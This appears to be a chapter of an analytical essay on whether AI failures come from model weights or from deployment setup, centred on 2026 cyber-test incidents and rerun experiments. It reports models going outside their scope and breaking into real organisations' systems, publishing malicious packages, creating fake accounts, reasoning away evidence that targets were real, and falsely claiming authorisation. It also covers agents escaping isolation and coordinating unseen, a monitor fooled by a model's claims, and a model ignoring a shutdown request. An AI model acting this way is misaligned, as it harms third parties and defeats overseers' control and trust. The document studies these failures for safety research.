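Researchers' names for directions can oversimplify what the directions do. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. Models trained on different bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. In Lu's models, differences between characters accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat, and much of the rest probably reflected the reply's topic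 and phrasing.

The invented characters provide the clearest warning, because the researchers knew what they had planted. Steering towards owls could make the trained model name the acacia in 60% of replies. Perhaps the owl and acacia directions simply overlapped, so that moving along one meant moving along the other. Hahm and colleagues tested this by removing the overlap. If v is the owl direction and u the acacia direction, they steered with

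v − (v · u / |u|²) u,

which has no component along u. The model still named the acacia in up to 70% of replies. Steering towards owls in the model without the documents never produced the acacia, even though its owl direction came from the same replies.

The percentages are rough because each setting had only ten replies and they come from the best of many layers and strengths. But the pattern suggests that the planted link lay at least partly in how the rest of the network responded to the owl direction. An investigator who found that direction and correctly labelled it "loves owls" would still have missed the trait that mattered.

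Internal evidence is most useful when it predicts a failure that another method then finds. Wang and colleagues noticed that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of a fine-tuning set was bad, although their tests still showed no misalignment. That increase alone could have been harmless. But Dubiński and colleagues later showed that models trained with 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to answer as a Python string. The two groups used different training mixtures, so the later result only suggests that the feature may have revealed a tendency that the ordinary questions missed. Running both tests on one model would show whether it had.

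Capping is also stronger evidence than steering a model into bad behaviour, because it tests whether limiting one direction would have prevented a failure that arose in a conversation. But the assistant axis measures only how far a model is from its usual character. What the model does once it has moved away depends on the conversation, so the distance alone can't explain why Llama encouraged self-harm instead of reciting poetry.

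Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common, and only a short period of fine-tuning separated the two models they compared. Investigators may have none of these advantages after a failure in a deployed product, and outsiders can't see a closed model's activations. Anthropic can see them in its own models, and says it is inspecting the internal states of the models involved in its 2026 cyber-test incidents and rerunning those models with targeted changes to the environment.

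## The 2026 cyber-test incidents: one faulty setup, several models

Between January and July 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests meant to stay inside a simulation. Anthropic had told each model that it didn't have internet access, when in fact it did. Several models were tested with the same faulty setup, and Anthropic could later rerun them with altered information, so these incidents allow comparisons that xAI never published for Grok.

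### What Anthropic told the models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three of the incidents. They happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into another machine on a network to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic's prompts described them as simulations without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But the machines were online, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The models had gone through their normal safety training but, as is usual in such tests, ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

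On 9 September Anthropic gave a fuller account and disclosed another incident, from January. The setups had other peculiarities besides the false statement about the internet:

| Model | Other features of the setup | What the model did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up didn't work | Gained control of a third party's machine | Assumed the machine belonged to the exercise |
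| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Took and altered a company's user data | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Exercise documents mentioned a real public software registry | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security firm's database | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated company's systems | Took the internet for a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

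These features support the configuration view. A human player who believed the network was sealed would also assume, at least at first, that anything they found there was part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website would be weak evidence that the player had reached the real internet. Anthropic also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

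However, the models reacted differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. In July, Anthropic compared the three models it knew about at the time. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 had doubts but reasoned them away, and the internal model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that the comparison was not controlled. Each model had faced a different exercise, so the difference could have come from the targets.

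The incidents also don't establish a failure rate. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but it doesn't report how many runs actually went online.

Other companies have reported similar accidents. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta disclosed that a testing error gave one of its models internet access and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. Only Anthropic's disclosures include enough experiments to test the explanation.

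### Three diagnoses in six weeks

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", the prompt's description of the internet. As evidence, it cited their written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

On 31 August Anthropic named an operational failure and two alignment issues. The first alignment issue was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted the evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the setup had contributed. It now advises test builders to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access".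 If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to misread what it finds. Anthropic also advises builders to check that each exercise has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.

By 9 September Anthropic had withdrawn the reasoning behind its first verdict, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now described the alignment issues as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and considered Mythos 5 the most worrying case. It still concluded that the "proximate cause of these incidents was a configuration error", but said the error had exposed misaligned behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed.

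The first diagnosis was the most convenient for a company selling these models, so the revisions deserve some credit. Not every record of the events reflects them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated database entry dated 1 September, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

### The same evidence in and out of context

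Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the software registry was real, publishing its package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate instances of the model each output from the run's tools, without the preceding history, and asking whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only three outputs (1%) as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and took no position on the other 27%.

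Anthropic calls the three cases "1% of all actions", but three is under 0.2% of the run's almost 1,900 actions. The percentages probably refer to a subset of about 270 outputs.

The 79% and the 1% also measure slightly different things, because the separate instances had to answer a question and the original model didn't have to. This explains little of the gap, since the original model judged only about 1.5% real even among the outputs on which it took a position. A bigger difference is that the separate instances hadn't read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. The experiment shows that context misled Mythos 5, but that context included both Anthropic's false statement and the model's own plans. Showing separate instances the original prompt along with each output would help separate their effects.

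Another of Anthropic's experiments partly does so. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The prompt's false statement was there from the start, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The record of the run, much of which the model had written, must have contributed. The software twice replaced a long stretch of this record with a summary, and after the second replacement the share rose back to about 40%.

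The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

### Reruns with altered information

Anthropic also reran the models from recorded points in the incidents, often with one thing changed, a method called resampling. In one set of reruns, which started just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added technical signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went outside its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs.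 Its false belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't explain much of its behaviour at that point.

A more explicit message worked better. When the output included a line identifying the host as on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 responded instead to being told that access was not allowed. When asked, it already identified the company as real 89% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made no difference, and the model still accessed the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and almost all of the remaining access was reading public pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced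 it to zero.

A missing instruction explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, as it did for GPT-5 and o3 in the shutdown experiments. But the model should also have raised the issue of ownership or permission, which it did in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked directly whether it had authorisation, it claimed to 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

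For Mythos 5, the timing of an instruction mattered as well as its content. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

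This weakens Anthropic's suggestion in July that clear limits in the original prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. If a reminder can lose this much of its effect in three turns, a sentence hundreds of actions back might do little. But a limit stated at the start could have stopped the model from adopting the plan, and these reruns began when the model was already moving toward it.

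### The model that stopped

In July the internal research model had been Anthropic's most encouraging example, because it recognised that a company was real and ended its attack without help. When the researchers reran it from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped the attack in only 5.5% of reruns. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced the rate to zero. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the company was real raised the rate to 100%.

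The model rarely stopped within ten actions, but it might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if the same biased argument carried over from one block to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, one run in which a model stops is poor evidence that newer models are safer.

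The internal model behaved far better when it was allowed to give up. The researchers changed the instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up, but a fault in Anthropic's software had disabled it, and the model tried to give up eight times before and during its attack. Having no way to quit an impossible task was therefore an important part of the setup, although the models still chose to go after something else.

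### What the activations add

Anthropic's researchers used two tools to compare the models' statements with their internal states. The first, a natural language autoencoder, produces a written description of a model's activations. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the description suggested that the environment was real. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It registered words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

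Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which may only restate what it was visibly writing. Anthropic also reports no comparison figure for the 19%, so readers can't tell how often the tool would label a simulated environment as real.

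The reruns have limits too. Language models did most of the grading, and people couldn't check every result. Another Claude model often simulated the responses to the tested model's actions, and the edited transcripts couldn't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The transcripts already contained harmful actions, so a model might have continued an attack that it wouldn't have started. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

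### Other models at the same decision points

The researchers also put other Claude models into the recorded situations just before each harmful step. This keeps the input fixed and changes the weights, the comparison that was missing in July. The approximate share of reruns in which each model did not go ahead on its next turn was:

| Model in the rerun | Mythos 5's incident | Internal model's incident | Opus 4.7's incident |
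|---|---|---|---|
| The model originally involved | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | Just under 50% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5 proceeded in most reruns, while Opus 5 never did when given the same transcript, so the setup alone can't explain the Mythos 5 incident. But Opus 5 almost always proceeded in the internal model's situation. A firm that tested Opus 5 on only one of these transcripts would have judged it safe or unsafe depending on which one it used.

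The table probably exaggerates how much worse the original models are. Each incident became known because a particular model failed in it, which biases the comparison against that model, much as if researchers had tuned a scenario until it failed. The other models were also reading a record of another model's actions. Anthropic notes that only a run from the beginning can show whether a newer model would have got into the same position.

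Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were even lower, at 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a stage in steady progress. Separate tests measured whether models would try to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming work, and there the newer models did better than the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

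In these simulations, an automated auditor was actively trying to bring out misbehaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

Restoring the missing cyber filters, which are used on Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents without any change to the weights. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, was less reliable. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claims that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A fault in the weights can therefore also disable part of the configuration meant to contain it.

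### What training had to do with it

Anthropic searched its models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for the models it examined, but didn't become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds, correct in these cases, that its environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

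The best evidence about training comes from Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included early environments designed to teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and added a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

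In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a point midway through, using a broader set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median scores were 6 for the midpoint model, 4 for the released Mythos 5, and 2 for the new version.

This comes close to changing one part of the training while keeping the rest fixed, so it supports the claim that the weights contained a tendency that different training would have weakened. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the boundary environments, because the penalty for asking questions could plausibly also make a model less likely to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic doesn't report a test of that penalty by itself.

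### Agents that broke out at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic contrasted the case with its own, pointing out that OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment. The isolation was defective, but the agents had no open connection and had to find and use the defect to get out.

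METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the report that METR published on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and 700 of them joined in the attack. According to METR's reconstruction, the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described an attempt to steal the solutions. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so even an investigator with full access can't assume an agent's record is true.

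An interest in the scoring program suggests reward hacking, and one of Anthropic's experiments fits that explanation. Its researchers built a simplified simulation of the attack with easy exploits, to test willingness rather than skill. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but the model that Anthropic had trained on 80 flawed environments did so in 38% of runs. In this simulation, the setup didn't produce the attack without a tendency added by training. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's models had acquired the same tendency in the same way.

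Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different faults. In all of them, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests. The lack of monitoring is a good explanation of why the attacks lasted so long, but not of why the models began them.

METR wants investigations to establish both the conditions of an incident and its causes in training, and it wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four Claude incidents independently. The agreement initially covers eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff. Two later METR publications cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws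 only on Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. A METR report of 5 November covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Independent evidence about Mythos 5 comes mainly from Britain's AISI.

### A test with the internet switched on deliberately

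AISI ran its own capture-the-flag tests from 25 to 28 July, with internet access deliberately enabled and the models' cyber filters switched off. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges; none is known to have caused harm. According to AlgeriaTech, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in 35 runs.

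Actions within one run aren't independent, so counting runs is fairer than counting actions. The 19 actions came from 10 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of those runs to Mythos 5. The other was Sol's, so such actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to such actions and had attempted the same mix of challenges, a gap this large in Sol's favour would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

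In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task as intended and wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was part of it. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to vouch for it, but the maintainer rejected it again. The internet connection in this test was not a mistake, yet the model's reasoning resembled that in the earlier incidents. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but still treated the developers as part of the test.

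AISI and Anthropic published reruns on 23 October. In Anthropic's reruns, which started from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Mythos 5's notes included a warning about harm to real people, added before the attack began, its rate fell from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

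Changing the model therefore lowered the rate by at least 70 percentage points, and changing the notes lowered it by 70. These reductions add up to more than the original 83, so they can't both be shares of it, as in the invented example of two models and two prompts.

Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when the researchers added evidence that it was dealing with real developers. AISI's researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then went ahead. AISI's summary may have put the model in a position more like the later stage of Anthropic's reruns, when the attack was already under way, which would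 explain why the warnings had so little effect.

AISI also found that the model wrongly called real targets simulated, but never wrongly called simulated targets real. If the model were simply confused, it would probably make some errors in both directions, so this supports Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected the evaluation.

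Anthropic's retrained version of Mythos 5 is evidence that training affects this behaviour. But the researchers measured its improvement in simulated scenarios, and the extra training environments could have taught it to recognise such scenarios and be careful in them. Its better behaviour would then be partly a response to being tested, and might disappear in real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written that the environment was simulated. But in the earlier blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much less when it concluded it was being tested. A model that thinks its target is fake may decide that an attack can't hurt anyone, while one that thinks an examiner is checking its conduct has a reason to hold back. Asking a model only whether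 its environment is real would miss this difference.

The newer models concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did. That seems to count against the idea that they behaved well because they had spotted the test. But models don't always write down what they notice, so a model could suspect a test and behave well because of it without mentioning the suspicion.

Researchers with access to the weights could look for an internal sign that a model suspects it is being tested, suppress it by steering, and count the attacks again. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were still as restrained, the case that training explains their restraint would be much stronger. Records of real use would be more direct evidence, but they may contain few comparable cases. Anthropic doesn't know how often a deployed model faces an impossible task with unclear limits.

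## Where the line between model and product falls

Anthropic first blamed its cyber-test incidents on the harness and later put part of the blame on the model. Both explanations depend on a distinction between the two. They are easy to separate as files, because the weights are in one and the system prompt is in another. It is harder to say whether a failure should be attributed to the model or the harness, or whether every failure can be attributed to only one of them.

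### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that examining a model alone can settle almost no question about its safety. In their main example, a phishing email says that a project has an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary business emails too. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

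Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the harm an output does depends on what people do with it, and that a malicious user can hide their plans from the model. If both are true, training can't prevent misuse without also blocking a great deal of legitimate use. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners can check attachments, and a company that reviews hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request.

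The premise about hidden plans applies only to misuse. The premise about harm and context also covers some failures nobody asked for, since a brisk tone that suits a coding tool could do damage on a crisis line. Neither premise fits Grok's recommendation of Hitler, because nobody had to deceive Grok to get it and it would have been offensive almost anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and reward hacking, but they don't work through those cases. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used.

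The argument about missing context also applies to accidents, but it excuses a model only for what it could not have worked out. In the cyber-test incidents, Anthropic wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, so they lacked a fact they needed. But Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when shown it out of context, so the model already had much of the information it needed.

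Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers sometimes do best to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A correction to the original essay supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They withdrew the exception but added that refusing all nudity is a worthwhile trade-off that developers can try to enforce in the model. So even when harm depends on context, the model may be a good place to prevent it, if little is lost by refusing harmless requests.

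Both essays are about where to put defences, not what causes a failure. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick has argued that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, though the key hasn't changed. A model's safety is like that power, while its tendency to match a user's tone is more like the key's shape. An operator can make a model unsafe by giving it a new tool or a new audience, without changing any of its tendencies. So safety can depend on the product even when the tendency behind a failure is in the weights.

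Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people treat safety as a property of the model because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could then certify a model before release and be liable only if the guarantee failed. After a failure, it can be more convenient to blame the deployment. xAI, for example, had an incentive to say that the Grok posts came from an update and not from the model it was about to sell.

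### Assessing a part before knowing its use

Engineers outside AI have long had to decide what they can learn about a component in isolation. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream safety" for the traditional practice of assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. It uses "upstream safety" for what AI developers do with a general model, such as testing whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. For a humanoid robot in a care home, for example, engineers would limit the force it can use on frail people. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

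Carmakers sometimes assess a part without knowing its final use, and call such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an assessment of this kind for an electric motor. A car might have a motor in each wheel, one on the rear axle and two at the front, or motors for the rear wheels only. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer has little hope of covering them all.

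McDermid and colleagues still think upstream tests can help, if developers describe a model's failures in terms that engineers can apply to a particular product. For example, models often do worse on data unlike their training data. The maker of a self-driving car would need to know whether the change from French to German road signs is enough to put the car on an unsafe path. They propose combining the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would have separate modules for the general model, the model as adapted to its purpose, and the whole system.

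Separate modules are less reassuring if parts meant to back each other up can fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues see this risk wherever one AI checks another, because models trained on the same data are likely to share weaknesses. Something similar happened when Anthropic's monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claims about being in a simulation. The monitor was reading the model's reasoning, so the two were not independent.

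### Text that moves from the prompt into the weights

Developers can also move behaviour across the line on purpose. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described context distillation, a way to train a model to act as if it had read a prompt that is no longer there. The developer puts a prompt C in front of many different texts, runs the original model on them, and records the probabilities it gives to the next token. A copy of the model then reads the same texts without C, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the recorded ones. For each text x, training reduces

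Σ p₀(w | C, x) × ln [p₀(w | C, x) / p(w | x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, p₀ is the original model's probability with the prompt, and p is the copy's probability without it. The sum is zero only when the two agree on every token.

Suppose an operator's prompt forbids recommending a competitor's products, which lowers the probability of such a recommendation from 40% to 2%. If the prompted model's behaviour is then successfully distilled into a copy, the copy recommends those products about 2% of the time with no prompt at all. If the instruction turns out to be harmful, someone now has to retrain the model, whereas before distillation the instruction's author could have deleted it in minutes. A tester who swaps models while keeping the prompt fixed would also now trace the behaviour to the weights.

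Yet the behaviour still began with the same sentence, which the same person wrote for the same reason. Experiments that vary the prompt or the model show where a tendency is stored at the time of the test, but not where it came from. The distilled model may also behave differently from the prompted original on texts unlike its training data, so distillation can create new failures as well as move old ones from the prompt into the model.

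User feedback carries settings into the weights less directly. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for the GPT-4o update that it later rolled back. People can rate only the answers a product shows them, and the product's prompt, memory and interface help shape those answers. Suppose a company's app tells the model to be enthusiastic, users reward the enthusiasm, and the company trains its next model on their ratings. The new model may then be enthusiastic even for an operator whose prompt never mentions tone. Someone checking a log of changes would trace the problem to the training run, although an app setting had helped select the training data months earlier. Settings are more likely to reach the weights this way from a developer's own app, because developers often exclude business customers' conversations from training.

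Obeying a prompt is itself a disposition of the model. Before post-training, a model may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions instead of carrying it out. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love for humanity. If developers train for compliance, every failure that results from obeying an instruction depends partly on a disposition that training put into the weights.

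That doesn't settle the question in favor of the trigger view. All commercial assistants follow instructions, so obedience rarely explains why one failed and another didn't. It helps explain failures when models differ in how much they obey or in what they refuse. Grok 4 obeyed too little when it ignored a plain request to allow a shutdown. An earlier Grok brought "white genocide" into conversations about baseball because it obeyed an instruction that a reasonable employee would have questioned.

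Developers can treat a failure to follow instructions as a fault in both the model and the product. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Similarly, a reminder stopped working on Mythos 5 within a few turns. OpenAI trained a model to remember better and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user if the model seems to be getting around a restriction.

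### The same belief from a prompt and from training

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether giving a model a belief through a prompt has the same effect as giving it that belief through training. The study used ten open-weight models and six beliefs from cognitive therapy, in opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. "Belief" here means a pattern in a model's responses, and the paper makes no claim about the model's experience.

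For the training route, the researchers trained separate versions of each model, each on about 340 short reactions to everyday events written from a single belief. They then gave each version a questionnaire that offered six replies to every situation, one for each belief, and counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of questions not covered in training, the trained belief's share of choices rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from a starting average of one in six.

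The prompt route left the weights unchanged and put the belief in the system prompt as a single sentence, a description of a character, or that description with some of the training examples. The most effective prompt for each model raised the share by 7 to 21 points.

The beliefs also affected other tasks. In one, models answered factual multiple-choice questions that had "I don't know" as an extra option. The table shows how much more probable that option was for a model with the belief that it is incapable than for the same model with the opposite belief:

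| Model | Belief from training | Belief from a prompt (largest effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 points | 8.5 points |

Wu and colleagues tested four models on four tasks, and prompts reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions involved Qwen3-8B and the belief that it is incapable. In one of them, the researchers told the model its answer was wrong and measured whether it stopped trying. Training changed the result by 9.2 points, and no prompt changed it by more than 2.6. On hard problems, however, prompting Qwen3-8B with the same belief made it up to 32 points more likely to give up, compared with 20.9 points for training. Testing the belief only through prompts would have revealed this effect but missed the other two.

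Training and character descriptions may also affect the model differently inside. When the researchers controlled for how similar in meaning each reply was to the training text, the trained belief still predicted the models' choices. When the belief came from a character description, the same correction reduced the effect from 0.28 to 0.02 on their scale, indistinguishable from zero. Perhaps a prompted model mostly picks replies that sound like the character, while training teaches something less tied to wording. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the descriptions named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measured.

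An operator can delete a prompted belief but not a trained one. Trained beliefs kept 44% to 88% of their effect on the questionnaire when the researchers replaced the system prompt used in training with a standard assistant prompt or removed it. A trained belief would therefore persist when other companies use the model in their products, though their prompts could weaken it considerably.

The researchers picked each model's best prompt for the questionnaire after seeing the results, which favours prompts. For these tests, they also measured the probabilities of prepared answers instead of having the models write their own. Even so, the results show that observers often can't tell from a behaviour alone which route produced it.

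### What 407 system prompts contain

Operators don't seem to set a model's values mainly through prompts. Patsakis and colleagues looked for statements about values in 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of the prompts. A simple program sorted the paragraphs by function and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, 5% to safety policy and 3% to the assistant's identity. Among lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about using tools and 56 about harmful content.

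Of the 155 statements about values in chatbot prompts, 152 urged caution or a commitment to truth. The researchers labeled every coding-agent prompt purely operational. When a coding agent declines to write malware, the cause is therefore probably its training or a filter. Most operators seem to take the licensed model's values for granted and use the prompt to explain the job.

One weakness of this inference is that the number of words about a subject doesn't measure their influence. xAI blamed Grok's posts on instructions that took up three lines. Patsakis and colleagues make the same point about safety rules, and they didn't run any models to test the prompts' effects. Some prompts also leave much of the model's behavior to its weights. In 85 of the files, the program found language telling the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. The two instructions may apply to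 different situations, but where they conflict, the model's training will influence which one it follows.

Safety policy takes up a smaller share of the leaked Claude prompts than of the published ones because the leaked prompts contain extra text about tools, not because they contain less about safety. The share is about 35% in the average published prompt and 9% in the average leaked one, but the leaked prompts are more than six times as long. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words on safety in the published version and 1,800 in the leaked one. Comparing only the shares could also give the misleading impression that the company advertised its values and then used something else.

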